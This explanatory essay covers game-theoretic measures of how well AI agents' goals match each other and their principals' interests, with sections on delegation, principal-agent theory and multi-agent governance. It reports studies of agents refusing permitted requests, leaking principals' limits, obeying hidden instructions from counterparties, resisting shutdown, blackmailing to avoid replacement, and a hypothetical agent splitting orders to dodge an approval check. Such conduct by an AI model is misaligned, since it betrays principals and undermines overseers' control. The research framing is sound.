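One could avoid this by giving more weight to the outcomes that players are likely to reach. Sourbut and colleagues considered weighting the equilibria, but rejected this because which equilibria occur depends partly on how capable the players are, and they wanted to measure preferences separately from ability. They also argue that the result of a game does not change how far the players' preferences agree. This is reasonable for describing the players' interests, but when the measure is used to predict behaviour, outcomes nobody expects can dominate it.

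### Splitting a game into two parts

Another approach separates what the players share from what they compete over. *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (2011) shows that every two-player game is the sum of a team game, in which both players get the same payoff, and a zero-sum game. This split is unique. In each cell of the payoff table, the team payoff is the average of the two players' payoffs, and each player's zero-sum payoff is their original payoff minus that average.

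| | Two-car game, shared part | Two-car game, zero-sum part | Prisoner's Dilemma, shared part | Prisoner's Dilemma, zero-sum part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both take A / both cooperate** | 3 | 0, 0 | 3 | 0, 0 |
| **First takes A, second B / first cooperates, second defects** | 4 | 2, −2 | 2.5 | −2.5, 2.5 |
| **First takes B, second A / first defects, second cooperates** | 4 | −2, 2 | 2.5 | 2.5, −2.5 |
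| **Both take B / both defect** | 0 | 0, 0 | 1 | 0, 0 |

Kalai and Kalai (2013), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, use this split to work out what each player should receive if the players can make binding agreements and pay each other. Each player gets the highest payoff in the shared part plus the payoff they can guarantee in the zero-sum part. This "coco" (cooperative-competitive) value agrees with earlier solutions by Nash, Harsanyi, Raiffa and Selten.

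In the two-car game, the highest shared payoff is 4 and each car can guarantee 0 in the zero-sum part, so each should get 4. They can do this by taking different roads and having the car on A pay 2 to the car on B. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player should get 3, which requires cooperation but no payment. The value reflects the gain from cooperation, which the alignment score of 0.08 obscured. But it assumes that the players can enforce an agreement, which players in a Prisoner's Dilemma cannot do.

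The two parts also help explain what players do without an agreement. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who switches from cooperation to defection always gains 2.5 in the zero-sum part. In the shared part, the player loses 0.5 if the other cooperates and 1.5 if the other defects. The zero-sum gain is larger in both cases, so both players defect. A car that switches from B to A always gains 2 in the zero-sum part. In the shared part, it gains 4 if the other car is on B and loses 1 if the other is on A, so A is always the better choice.

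Böörs, Wängberg and colleagues (2021) use these incentives in *Classification by decomposition* to sort symmetric games with two actions per player. They first grouped games only by the direction of the incentives, but this put the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt together. Comparing the strengths of the incentives as well produced 24 classes that separate the standard games. They report some preliminary support for the classification from computer experiments with evolving strategies.

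Splitting each game into a zero-sum part and a shared part shows why the Stag Hunt and the hotel game get the same alignment score. A hunter who abandons the stag gains 1 in the zero-sum part and loses 2 in the shared part only if the other hunter stays with the stag. If we double the hotel game's payoffs, an assistant that holds several rooms instead of one also gains 1 in the zero-sum part, but it loses 2 in the shared part only if the other assistant holds several rooms too. The two games contain the same amounts of common and competing interest, but in the shared part the hunters do better only if both hunt the stag, while the assistants do worse only if both hold several rooms.

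### Other indices

Demuynck, Seel and Tran (2022), in *An Index of Competitiveness and Cooperativeness for Normal-Form Games*, turn the same split into a single number. They centre each player's payoffs and then calculate the share of the total variation that comes from the zero-sum part. The index is 0 for common interest and 1 for a constant-sum game. It is about 0.43 for the two-car game and 0.85 for the Prisoner's Dilemma. When two players' payoffs are equal in size, collective alignment equals 1 minus the square root of the index.

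In an online appendix, Demuynck and colleagues compare their index with the coco value using games with the same coco value but very different levels of conflict. In one game, the second player always gets 50 more than the first, so their interests are the same and the index is 0. In another, the first player loses at least 150 in every cell while the second gets at least 350, and the index is 0.997. The coco value of both games is 95 for the first player and 145 for the second. In the high-conflict game, the players can reach it only if they choose a cell that gives them −180 and 420 and the second player then pays the first 275. Without a way to enforce that payment, the first player has little reason to cooperate.

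Some evidence suggests that the index tracks human behaviour. Demuynck and colleagues applied it to a 1998 experiment in which contestants divided their resources between producing wealth and fighting over it. In one version, spending more on fighting gave a contestant a proportionally larger share of the wealth, and the index was 0.24. In the other, the contestant who spent more got a much larger share, and the index was 0.43. Contestants fought more and earned less in the version with the higher index.

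Evidence from Prisoner's Dilemmas suggests that a single number doesn't capture everything that matters to players. Using data on earlier experiments, Demuynck and colleagues found that their index correlated at 0.64 with the proportion of a player's payoff lost by cooperating with a defector, but at −0.01 with the proportion gained by defecting against a cooperator. These quantities resemble Clifton's fear and greed, respectively. Two Prisoner's Dilemmas can therefore have the same index even if players have a much greater temptation to exploit a cooperative partner in one of them.

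Researchers disagree about whether some changes to a game increase conflict or reduce it. In 1970, the political scientist Robert Axelrod proposed measuring conflict of interest by comparing what the players demand with what they can have together. If we draw a rectangle with one corner at the payoffs the players get when they fail to agree and the opposite corner at the best payoff each could hope for, Axelrod's index is the share of the rectangle that the players cannot reach together. Hausken (2007), in *Stubbornness, Power, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Multiple Equilibria*, considers games where each player prefers a different equilibrium. For example, suppose one equilibrium pays the players 4 and 3, the other pays them 3 and 4, and they get 1 and 2 if neither gives in. If those are the highest payoffs available, Axelrod's index is 1/6. If both players got 0 when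 they failed to agree, the index would fall to 1/16.

Hausken argues that conflict should rise in such a case. If Tom loses nothing by holding out, Maria can be sure that he will, so she gives in and there is no fight. If both would lose something by holding out, each may gamble that the other will yield. Axelrod's index measures how incompatible the players' demands are, while Hausken wants to know how often they will carry out their threats.

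One can also score a player's behaviour instead of the players' interests. Given what Maria does, Tom scores 1 if his choice gives her the best payoff he could have given her, 0 if it gives her the worst, and something in between otherwise. The score is undefined if his choice makes no difference to her payoff. In the two-car game, both cars score 0 when they both take A, because each could have given the other 6 instead of 3 by taking B. Two players can score differently toward each other. If Maria cooperates in a Prisoner's Dilemma and Tom defects, Maria scores 1 toward Tom and Tom scores 0 toward Maria. The measure shows how much one player helps another, but a high score doesn't mean that their interests agree. Even in matching pennies, where their interests are opposed, Tom can score 1 by losing on purpose.

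### Estimating interests from data

All of these calculations assume that we know the payoffs. Sourbut and colleagues tested how well an observer could estimate alignment after seeing only some combinations of actions and the resulting payoffs. The observer calculated alignment as if those were the only outcomes. Across 100 random games of various sizes, with up to 10,000 outcomes, alignment was much easier to estimate than capabilities, meaning how well agents pursue their own goals and how well they work together.

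Capabilities are harder to estimate because the observer has to compare what the agents achieved with what they could have achieved. If the agents are good at avoiding bad outcomes, the observer may never see those outcomes. To estimate capabilities, Sourbut and colleagues had to assume that payoffs were never negative and that the observer could watch the agents both alone and together.

The result for alignment is encouraging, but it depends on having a representative sample of outcomes. In a randomly generated game, the outcomes an observer misses should resemble the ones in the sample, but real players leave outcomes unreached for a reason. If Maria's and Tom's cars both take A every day, an observer sees payoffs of 3 and 3 and learns nothing about the other three cells. Sourbut and colleagues point out that if we weight outcomes by how often they occur, alignment becomes closely related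 to the correlation between the payoffs the players receive. But this weighting ignores any disagreement about outcomes that never happen. Two companies might cooperate for years and still disagree completely about what to do if one of them faced bankruptcy.

The observer in the experiment also saw the payoffs themselves, which real observers often can't. Someone who sees only choices has to infer the payoffs, and even a complete record of choices may not be enough. Suppose we add 5 to each player's payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma above whenever the other player defects.

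| | Tom cooperates | Tom defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Maria cooperates** | Maria 3, Tom 3 | Maria 5, Tom 5 |
| **Maria defects** | Maria 5, Tom 5 | Maria 6, Tom 6 |

Each player still gains 2 by defecting if the other cooperates, and 1 if the other defects. Rational players who care only about their own payoffs would therefore make the same choices in both games, whatever they expected the other to do. But the players in the new game have a common interest, and their collective alignment is 1 instead of 0.08. We can't detect this difference from their choices because Maria never chooses what Tom does. To find out whether she wants him to cooperate, we would need other evidence, such as her answer to a direct question or how much she would pay to change his choice.

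Choices are also ambiguous if the chooser can make mistakes. If Maria's car takes the beachfront road, she may prefer the view, or the car may have misjudged the traffic on the autobahn. An observer can tell these explanations apart only by assuming something about how well the car chooses.

Even if we knew each person's preferences perfectly, we would still need to decide how to compare them. Maria's choices don't determine the unit of her payoffs, but collective alignment gives more weight to players with larger payoffs. If we multiply the payoffs of Maria's car by 10, its preferences stay the same, but collective alignment rises from 0.35 to 0.78. The car now accounts for most of the group's total, so the average distance from the group shrinks. On the index of Demuynck and colleagues, conflict instead increases slightly, from 0.43 to 0.49. If we multiply one player's payoffs in matching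 pennies by 10, collective alignment is 0.67, although the players' interests are still completely opposed.

We could avoid this by scaling everyone's payoffs to the same size before comparing them, which leaves only the correlation. But then one traveller's slight preference for a sea view would count as much as a wheelchair user's need for a ground-floor room. Sourbut and colleagues keep the sizes because they want to know how well the group does overall, which depends on how much is at stake for each person.

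*Engineering Cooperation in Two-Player Strategic Games* (2010), an earlier draft of Kalai and Kalai's work, assumes that payoffs are in money or that we can measure them in money, which lets us add them up and calculate side payments. This assumption is natural for two firms, but less so for two people. If Maria would pay $200 for the last hotel room and Tom only $50, she may need it more, or she may be richer.

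## The agents' goals and the principals' interests

A payoff table can describe the agents' goals or their principals' interests. If the two differ, the system's class can depend on which one the table describes. *Post-AGI Economies* (2026), a paper on welfare economics, counts only the principals' welfare, not that of their AI delegates. If a delegate pursues something other than what its principal wants, the principal bears the loss. If one agent delegates to another, the loss still falls on the principal at the start of the chain.

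Training can give an agent aims that differ from its principal's. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) describes a reward for training small language models to bargain on a buyer's behalf. The reward is 1 if the buyer pays the lowest price the seller would accept, and 0 if the buyer pays their maximum or more, or if there is no deal. Suppose Maria would pay at most $100 for a bicycle. She would rather go without it than pay $120, but this reward gives her agent no reason to prefer either outcome.

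### The delegation game

Sourbut and colleagues model this difference with a delegation game. Each principal has one agent, and only the agents act. One table gives the agents' payoffs for each combination of actions, and a second table gives the principals' payoffs for the same combinations. In the two-car example, both cars take the autobahn (A) instead of the beachfront road (B), but their passengers' payoffs are different:

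| | Tom's car takes A | Tom's car takes B |
|---|---|---|
| **Maria's car takes A** | Maria 2, Tom 3 | Maria 3, Tom 3 |
| **Maria's car takes B** | Maria 4, Tom 6 | Maria 3, Tom 0 |

Maria and Tom both like the bottom left cell best, where she gets the beachfront and he gets an empty autobahn. The cars instead put them in the top left cell, which is Maria's worst outcome and gives Tom half of what he could have had.

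Sourbut and colleagues call it a control failure when an agent does not act as its principal would want. Maria's car fails her because it has different preferences, but a car that shared her preferences could also fail her by miscalculating the route. In a cooperation failure, the agents do badly together even if each serves its principal faithfully. The two charitable funds in the Prisoner's Dilemma would have this problem even with perfectly loyal AIs.

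### Measuring control and cooperation

Individual alignment measures how far one agent agrees with its own principal. To calculate it, we centre and scale the agent's and the principal's payoffs in the same way as for collective alignment, and then compare the two lists:

individual alignment = 1 − ½ × ‖pᵢ − vᵢ‖

Here pᵢ is the principal's scaled list and vᵢ is the agent's. The score is 1 if their preferences are identical and 0 if they are exactly opposite. With the Euclidean norm, Tom's car scores 0.90 and Maria's car scores 0.24, which is slightly worse than the 0.29 her car would score if its payoffs were uncorrelated with hers.

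Individual capability measures how well an agent pursues its own goals, given what the other agents do:

individual capability = (payoff achieved − worst available) / (best available − worst available)

If Maria's car takes A, Tom's car can get 3 by taking A or 2 by taking B, so it scores 1 for taking A, 0 for taking B, and 0.5 for choosing by a fair coin toss. Because the formula uses the agent's payoffs, Maria's car scores 1 for taking the road she doesn't want. She would be better off with a less capable car that took the beachfront road by mistake.

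When agents serve their principals, a more capable agent can get its principal a better deal. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents represented both buyers and sellers in a marketplace for the company's employees. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reported that 69 employees took part for a week in December 2025, each with a $100 budget. Stronger models negotiated better prices, and the people with weaker agents did not notice they were losing out.

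Collective capability measures how well the agents work together:

collective capability = (w − w_ε) / (w⋆ − w₀)

In this formula, w is the average payoff the agents achieve, w⋆ is the highest average possible, and w₀ is the lowest average in any Nash equilibrium. The remaining term, w_ε, is the lowest average in any near-equilibrium, where agents can make mistakes as large as their individual capabilities imply. In the two-car game, w₀ is 3 and w⋆ is 4. Two capable cars have a collective capability of 0 if they always take A, and 1 if they take turns using the autobahn alone.

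The measure does not depend on how the agents cooperate, whether through promises, conversation or shared rules. But it is hard to reconcile with the measure of individual capability. When the cars take turns, the one on the beachfront road gets 2 although it could have got 3, so it scores 0 for individual capability. Sourbut and colleagues suggest in a footnote that agents with better ways of cooperating would not face a true Prisoner's Dilemma. On this view, we should include any binding promise in the payoff table before we judge each agent's choice.

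### A limit on the principals' loss

The principals' loss is the best average payoff they could have had minus the average they actually get. In the two-car game, it is 5 minus 2.5, or 2.5. Theorem 1 of Sourbut and colleagues puts an upper limit on this loss:

loss ≤ (4K/n) Σ sᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + r(w₀ − w_ε) + r(1 − CC)(w⋆ − w₀) + R

| Term | Source of the loss | The term is zero if |
|---|---|---|
| **(4K/n) Σ sᵢ(1 − IAᵢ)** | Agents want something different from their principals | Every agent shares its principal's preferences |
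| **r(w₀ − w_ε)** | Agents make mistakes in pursuing their own goals | Every agent has an individual capability of 1 |
| **r(1 − CC)(w⋆ − w₀)** | Agents fail to work together | Their collective capability is 1, or every equilibrium is already as good as possible for them |
| **R** | Agents as a group give the parties different weights than the principals' payoffs do | Each principal's payoffs have the same size relative to its agent's, or all the agents have identical preferences |

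IAᵢ is the individual alignment of agent i, CC is collective capability, n is the number of principals, and sᵢ is the size of principal i's payoffs before scaling. K converts the overall distance between two lists into a limit on their difference in any one outcome, and equals 1 with the Euclidean norm. r converts the agents' units into the principals'.

The last row of the table matters even if the agents are perfectly loyal and capable. Suppose a hotel's last room is worth $200 to Maria and $50 to Tom, but each one's assistant counts getting the room as 1 and missing it as 0. Each assistant shares its principal's preferences, but together they have no reason to give the room to Maria rather than Tom. Sourbut and colleagues prove that perfectly aligned and capable agents always reach the principals' Pareto frontier but may not reach the point with the highest average payoff.

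The limit can be too loose to be useful. For two capable cars that both take A, it is about 4.3, of which 3.0 comes from the cars' misaligned preferences. But the passengers' average payoff ranges only from 1.5 to 5, so that average can never fall by more than 3.5.

Lemma 2 shows that controlling each agent perfectly is not enough to prevent a large loss. Its proof uses a Prisoner's Dilemma in which defecting brings only a tiny gain. Suppose payoffs range from 0 to 1, and each principal gets 0.99 if both agents cooperate and 0.01 if both defect, while a lone defector's principal gets 1 and the other gets 0. An agent that shares its principal's preferences gains 0.01 by defecting, whatever the other does. Both agents therefore defect, and each principal gets 0.98 less than if both had cooperated. If the gain from defecting is made smaller, the loss can be made as close to 1 as we like.

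Sourbut and colleagues also ran a simulation in which they varied one of the four measures at a time and held the others at 0.9. At each step, they generated 25 random delegation games with about ten outcomes each and averaged the principals' payoffs over the outcomes that agents with those capabilities could reach. The principals did better as any of the measures rose. Alignment mattered more than capability, which the researchers attribute to coordination being easy in such small games. The collective alignment they varied was between the principals, and when it was low, it limited how well the principals could do even if their agents performed well.

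The same pattern appeared in games with up to 1,000 outcomes and with the other measures fixed at values from 0 to 1, though the theorem's limit became looser in larger games. The simulation contained no AI agents, so it shows how the four measures affect principals within the model, but not how well the model describes AI systems.

### When the agents and principals fall into different classes

Maria's and Tom's interests agree more than their cars' goals do, with a collective alignment of 0.63 compared with 0.35. The passengers still have mixed motives under the strict definition, because they disagree about whether both cars on A would be worse than both on B. But they have the same favourite outcome, and they miss it only because each car pursues something else.

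Agents' goals can also diverge when there is only one principal. If a shop judges two sales agents by their own sales, each has a reason to take customers from the other, although this gains the shop nothing. *BazaarBench* (2026) shows how targets can affect agents in a simulated marketplace for private buyers and sellers. Adding sales targets and deadlines to the prompt increased attempts to promise one item to several buyers from 71 to 107. The prompt did not ask the agents to break any rules. The agents also made about a third more deals, so some of the increase may reflect more trading, but all five models made more such attempts.

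The opposite mismatch occurs when the principals' interests are opposed but their agents cooperate. Suppose Maria and Tom have to divide an inheritance of $100, and a court will split it equally at no cost if their assistants do not settle. Each wants as much money as possible, so one's gain is the other's loss. But training has rewarded both assistants for reaching a settlement, whatever its terms. The assistants therefore share the goal of settling, and giving Maria $90 and Tom $10 serves that goal just as well as an equal split would.

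The principals' loss in Theorem 1 would be zero here, because the average is $50 however the assistants divide the money. Yet Tom would have $40 less than the court would have given him. When principals are opposed, an average hides the harm that a disloyal agent can do, so we have to look at each principal separately. Such secret cooperation would be a form of collusion, but two agents from the same company do not necessarily cooperate like this. Stronger models had an advantage in Project Deal, which suggests that the Claude agents were still bargaining against each other.

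### Agents that yield to the other side

An agent may also give in to the party it is bargaining with. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, published in June 2026, introduced a test of this called PrincipalBench. It has 75 tasks in which a principal gives the agent instructions and private information, and a second language model plays the other party. In one task, the agent sells a used Honda Civic for an owner who is asking $15,000 but would accept $12,000. The buyer immediately asks for the lowest acceptable price. The agent fails if it names the owner's limit, or even says it can neither confirm nor deny that there is one. Other tasks test for excessive caution. In one, the principal wants to share a bread recipe with a coworker, and the agent fails if it refuses.

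The researchers tested 13 models on 36 of these tasks. They used three prompts: one with no loyalty instructions, one with seven rules for protecting the principal, and one that also told the agent whether it was talking to its principal. They ran each model five times on all 108 combinations of task and prompt. A program searched for leaked facts, and other language models judged whether the agent had harmed its principal.

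| | Harm to the principal | Needless refusals | Leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nine models** | 5.5–19.5% | 14% | 12% |
| **GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3.5-27B** | 53.6–75.3% | 67% | 3% |

The remaining model, GLM-4.6, scored 46 percent for harm. Needless refusals count as harm, and they explain most of the difference between the two groups. The models with the worst scores often refused to do what their own principals wanted, but they leaked less than the better group and did not side with the other party more often. On 24 new tasks, the better group leaked in 18 percent of cases.

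The loyalty rules had little effect overall. In one set of runs, the nine models averaged 15 to 16 percent harm with or without them. Attempts to reduce leaks tended to increase refusals, and vice versa. One of the two authors works at Pine AI, which sells agents that handle phone disputes for customers.

In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) tested 17 open-weight models on 1,435 negotiations over matters such as refunds and deposits. The other party followed a fixed program, and a simulated principal could answer the agent's questions. To succeed, an agent had to reach a deal within its principal's limits, or walk away if no such deal existed, without exceeding its authority or revealing confidential information. The models succeeded in 6 to 75 percent of cases, compared with 92 percent for a simple rule-based program. Of the 13,755 agreements the models reached, 48 percent involved at least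 one breach of duty.

In 16 of the 17 models, the agent revealed its principal's limit more often than it accepted a deal beyond it. Revealing the limit hurt the principal because the other party then offered exactly that amount and held firm. When Liu added a sentence to the rule-following program's messages that revealed the limit, the program lost everything it had gained by negotiating. Liu notes that this test is harsher than bargaining with current language models, which often fail to exploit a limit they know.

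Liu also tried the loyalty rules from PrincipalBench on one model, Qwen3.5-9B. The model committed fewer breaches, but it reached agreements in 26 percent of cases, down from 59 percent, and its success rate fell by 7 percentage points.

These studies show control failures, but they don't establish what goals the agents had. An agent may reveal a limit because it is bad at bargaining, which is a lack of capability, or because it has learned to help whoever it is talking to, which is closer to misalignment. When the other party's messages contained hidden instructions, Liu's models followed them in 5 to 57 percent of cases, so they sometimes acted as if the other party were their principal. The principals' interests stay the same in all these cases, so the owner of the Honda still wants a high price even when the agent bargains badly.

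### The principal-agent argument

Economists have long studied similar problems among people. In a principal-agent problem, someone delegates work to an agent who has different information and may have different goals. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, a position paper from January 2026, argues that the same theory applies when one AI agent delegates to others. Its argument runs as follows:

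1. Each sub-agent receives information about its own task that the delegating agent does not automatically see.
2. Showing the principal everything would be costly. People have limited time, language models can read only so much text at once, and neither can easily interpret the calculations inside a model.
3. The sub-agents therefore have relevant information that the principal lacks.
4. The sub-agents may also have goals that conflict with the principal's.
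5. An agent with private information and a conflicting goal can have a reason to hide or distort what it knows, leaving the principal with a worse result.

Economists distinguish two forms of this problem. In moral hazard, the principal cannot see what the agent does, as when a worker secretly puts in little effort. In adverse selection, the agent knows something important about itself or its product before the deal, as when a seller knows a car is defective. The position paper describes an AI agent that secretly works against its principal as moral hazard, and one that pretends to be aligned until deployment as adverse selection.

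The paper suggests designing better incentives, and gives the example of a mine owner who cannot see how hard a worker is working. The mine earns $2,000 if the worker finds gold and $500 otherwise, and working hard raises the chance of finding gold from one in three to two in three. With a fixed wage, the worker has no reason to work hard. A $100 bonus for finding gold gives the worker a reason, and raises the owner's expected profit from $1,000 to about $1,433.

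The claims about private information are convincing even for loyal agents. A coding agent that explores thousands of files will learn things its orchestrator doesn't know, and passing on everything would defeat the purpose of delegating. But the paper grants that private information causes no problem if the agents' incentives are fully aligned and they report truthfully. The argument therefore depends on whether their goals conflict.

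*ALIGN* (2026) models one principal that chooses among answers from several language-model agents. It makes the more optimistic assumption that the agents do not systematically dislike the answers the principal values. Under this and other assumptions, it proves that the principal can get better answers by recruiting more agents of comparable ability. Both papers treat delegation as a principal-agent problem, but they reach different conclusions because they start with different assumptions about the agents' goals.

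The remedy also depends on those goals. The mine owner's bonus works because the worker wants money, but it is less clear what would serve as a bonus for a language model. The position paper answers a related objection by arguing that we can reasonably model these agents as maximising a payoff, because developers train and deploy them to optimise objectives. But an agent may not end up pursuing the objective it was trained on. The paper also concedes that it remains unclear what counts as a contract between a person and a language model.

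### Do language-model agents have goals of their own?

The position paper supports its premise about conflicting goals with experiments in which models blackmailed officials or leaked secrets when they had no other way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals. It concludes from these and similar results that agents can develop goals nobody gave them, such as self-preservation. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) explains such behaviour without assuming a survival instinct. An agent usually has to keep running to finish its task, so almost any goal gives it a reason to avoid being switched off.

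Experiments on shutdown fit this explanation fairly well. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports more than 100,000 trials with 13 models. Several, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered with a shutdown mechanism to complete a simple task. How often they did so depended on the model and on how clearly the prompt told them to allow shutdown. Surprisingly, they were less likely to obey this instruction when it was in the system prompt, where developers usually put standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message.

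*Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, examines Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning in one of these settings. The model appeared to resist shutdown because it treated completing the task as its main goal. When the researchers stated explicitly that allowing shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared. This is good evidence against self-preservation as the main cause in that setting, but it doesn't rule out a more general drive in other models or circumstances.

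The prompt's wording also made a large difference for one model in a simulation of scarce resources. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), GPT-4o attacked another agent for its energy in 83.3 percent of trials, but in only 16.7 percent when the prompt described the situation as a game. These percentages would result from five attacks in six trials and one attack in six, so they may rest on very few trials. Four other models never attacked with either prompt.

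Other research suggests that agents can pursue a goal inconsistently. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) placed an agent in a simple grid world. The agent reliably fetched a key when it needed one to open a door on the way to its goal. But when the researchers removed the door, the useless key still influenced the agent's path and appeared to attract it.

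Inferring goals from behaviour like this is difficult. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that we can often guess what an animal believes because we know that it wants food, safety or a mate. We are unsure of both the goals and the beliefs of a language model, so several explanations may fit the same action.

The evidence supports a weaker premise than the position paper's. Agents can put too much weight on a goal from their instructions and ignore something else their principal wants. It is less clear that they have goals of their own that last from one task to another. Most of the models in the shutdown and resource experiments are more than a year old, and newer ones may behave differently. The weaker premise is still enough to produce a control failure, but a clearer instruction may then work where a bonus would not.

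Sourbut and colleagues treat an agent's payoffs in the delegation game as a description of the preferences that its behaviour reflects, so the agent need not have inner drives. They also say that AI systems may have no welfare in the ordinary sense. This description of preferences works well if an agent chooses consistently. But if a small change in the prompt reverses its choices, a payoff table that fits them under one prompt may be wrong under another.

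### When the agents' goals can stand in for the principals' interests

Several taxonomies, including that of Hammond and colleagues, classify settings by the agents' goals or payoffs. This gives the same result as classifying by the principals' interests if every agent shares its principal's preferences exactly, because the agents' payoff table then differs from the principals' only in its units.

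If the agents are imperfectly aligned, we can limit the error for two principals by scaling everyone's payoffs to the same size. The collective alignment of the principals then differs from that of their agents by no more than this:

(1 − IA₁) + (1 − IA₂)

This follows from the distances between the lists of payoffs. If each agent is close to its own principal, the distance between the two principals must be similar to the distance between the two agents. When both agents have an individual alignment of 0.95, the agents' score and the principals' score can differ by at most 0.1. For Maria's and Tom's cars, the limit is 0.86, so one can tell little from the cars' score about how far their passengers agree. Even a small difference between the scores can move a setting from common interest to mixed motives.

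The right table also depends on what we want to know. We need the cars' payoffs to predict which roads they will take, and the passengers' payoffs to judge whether the result is good for them. For a firm's coding agents, goals and interests may be close enough if the firm can test the finished software and the agents have no separate targets. In a negotiation, an agent's instructions may match its principal's interests perfectly, but the loyalty tests show that the agent still may not act on them.

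## One owner or several

Ownership is usually easier to establish than interests, but it is an unreliable substitute for them. A contract or an account name often shows who owns an agent, but not how the owner ranks the possible outcomes. Even in ordinary cases, agents with one owner may not share a goal, and agents with different owners may not clash. Ownership does help to show who can step in when the agents cause trouble.

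### The benevolent-agent assumption

Researchers in distributed AI, a field that took shape in the 1970s and 1980s, studied how several programs could solve a problem together. The programs usually had a single designer, so researchers assumed the programs would help one another whenever they could. Even systems that looked like markets relied on this assumption. In the contract net, which Reid Smith described in 1980, one program announces a task, others bid for it, and the first awards it to the most suitable bidder. A bid describes how well a program could do the task, and a designer who owns all the bidders has no reason to make them exaggerate.

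In *Deals among Rational Agents* (1985), Jeffrey Rosenschein and Michael Genesereth dropped the assumption that agents are benevolent to one another. Each of their agents has its own payoffs and helps another only if it gains from helping. But the agents can exchange offers and make binding promises. This lets two agents in a Prisoner's Dilemma cooperate, because each can promise to cooperate if the other does. The conditional donations that Conitzer and Oesterheld suggest for the two charitable funds work the same way.

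Sarit Kraus argued for studying mixed motives in *Negotiation and Cooperation in Multi-Agent Environments* (1997). Agents may want different shares of a resource, yet all lose if they can't agree. Kraus borrowed bargaining models from game theory for such cases.

In all these models, conflict comes from differences between the agents' payoffs. Separate owners are one source of such differences, but a single owner can create them too.

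### Four combinations

The number of principals and the agreement between the agents' goals can combine in four ways:

| | The agents' goals agree | The agents' goals differ |
|---|---|---|
| **One principal** | Carlini's 16 coding agents building a C compiler | DeepMind's AlphaZero playing chess against itself |
| **Several principals** | Waymo's and Zoox's driverless cars avoiding a crash | Claude agents bargaining for buyers and sellers in Project Deal |

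AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go by playing both sides of many games. Each side tried to beat the other, but DeepMind's only interest was to produce a strong player. An owner may want its agents to be rivals, as a firm also does when it has one agent attack another to find the second agent's weaknesses.

The two car companies compete for passengers, but both lose if their cars collide. Their interests are common if the only possible outcomes are a crash and a safe journey. If the cars meet in a street too narrow for both, each company also wants the other's car to wait, so their motives are mixed, as in the game of Chicken.

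Competitors often share an interest in one part of their business. Reid and colleagues describe a 2025 trial in which 13 banks worked with the payments network Swift to detect fraud. All the banks wanted to catch criminals who move between institutions, but none wanted to give the others its customer data, so they shared patterns. Competitors can also share an interest that harms their customers. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations that adopted pricing algorithms. In markets with two or three stations, profit margins rose by roughly 36 percent, although the algorithms had no channel for communicating.

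Separate principals can run into problems even when they share a goal. The two engineers in the MPAC paper both want working login code, but their agents can still overwrite each other's changes. MPAC requires or encourages each agent to announce what it plans to change, so that a coordinating program can spot overlaps before work starts. Qian and colleagues tested this with three agents reviewing code, and compared it with a process in which the agents took turns and a person mediated. With MPAC, coordination took 3 seconds instead of 69, and the total time was 27 seconds instead of 132. The agents spent about as long on their own decisions in both processes, so nearly all the time saved was waiting time. The comparison favours MPAC because taking turns is slow by design, but it shows that separate principals can lose a lot of time to coordination even when their interests agree.

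### Separate targets inside one firm

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) covers systems in which one organisation controls how every agent is set up. It still lists mixed motives among six ways such a system can fail. In its hypothetical example, a retailer has one agent that tries to keep products available and another that tries to limit the money tied up in unsold stock.

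After noticing that a product sometimes sells out, the inventory agent orders enough for three months. The cash-flow agent delays the orders. The inventory agent responds by marking every order as critical, so the cash-flow agent starts requiring the finance chief's approval for anything over $10,000. The inventory agent then splits its orders into purchases of $9,999. The retailer loses its bulk discounts and ends up with too much of some products and too little of others, while both agents meet their targets.

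Some invented figures show where the clash comes from:

| Stock held | Orders filled on time | Money tied up | Retailer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One month's** | 90% | $1 million | $80,000 |
| **Two months'** | 97% | $2 million | $100,000 |
| **Three months'** | 99% | $3 million | $90,000 |

The retailer does best with two months' stock. But an agent judged only by the orders it fills prefers three months' stock, and an agent judged only by the money tied up prefers one. Although the retailer's own preferences are consistent, the two agents rank the outcomes in opposite orders because each agent's target omits a cost that the other's includes.

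If the retailer judged both agents by its profit, both would choose two months' stock. This is not always practical, because profit depends on many things that neither agent controls, and the retailer could learn little from a good month about which agent had done its job well. The retailer could instead keep the separate targets and charge the inventory agent for the money it ties up. If the charge reflected the true cost, that agent would have no reason to order a third month's stock.

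A shared target would not prevent every failure of this kind. In another of the 2025 report's examples, a forecasting agent predicts a 300 percent surge in demand for old games consoles. One agent orders a large stock, assuming prices will stay the same, while another raises the price by 250 percent. The customers disappear just as the consoles arrive. Reid and colleagues attribute this to the agents' failure to consider what the others would do. Even if both agents had aimed only to maximise the retailer's profit, each would still have needed information about the other's plan.

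So far there is little evidence of how often agents clash inside real firms. Reid and colleagues consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups for their 2026 report. Organisations had many agents but rarely connected them on purpose, and the researchers had not yet seen one that linked agents across several business functions. Agents working for different employees did sometimes meet through shared documents, calendars or code. The retailer's problem is therefore a plausible prediction about systems that firms have not yet built.

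### Three tiers of governance

The 2026 report sorts deployments by the minimum set of rules that binds any two agents that interact. It has three tiers:

| Tier | Who sets the rules | Why one party might trust another's agent | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Singular governance** | One organisation sets them for every agent | The organisation knows where each agent came from | A company's coding agents working on its private code |
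| **Federated governance** | Several organisations agree on rules, or accept those of a mediator | All of them have accepted the same framework | Retailers' pricing agents in Amazon's marketplace |
| **Open environments** | No central authority exists, though some parties may adopt voluntary standards | They can verify some claims, or have no basis for trust | A personal assistant dealing with unknown agents on the web |

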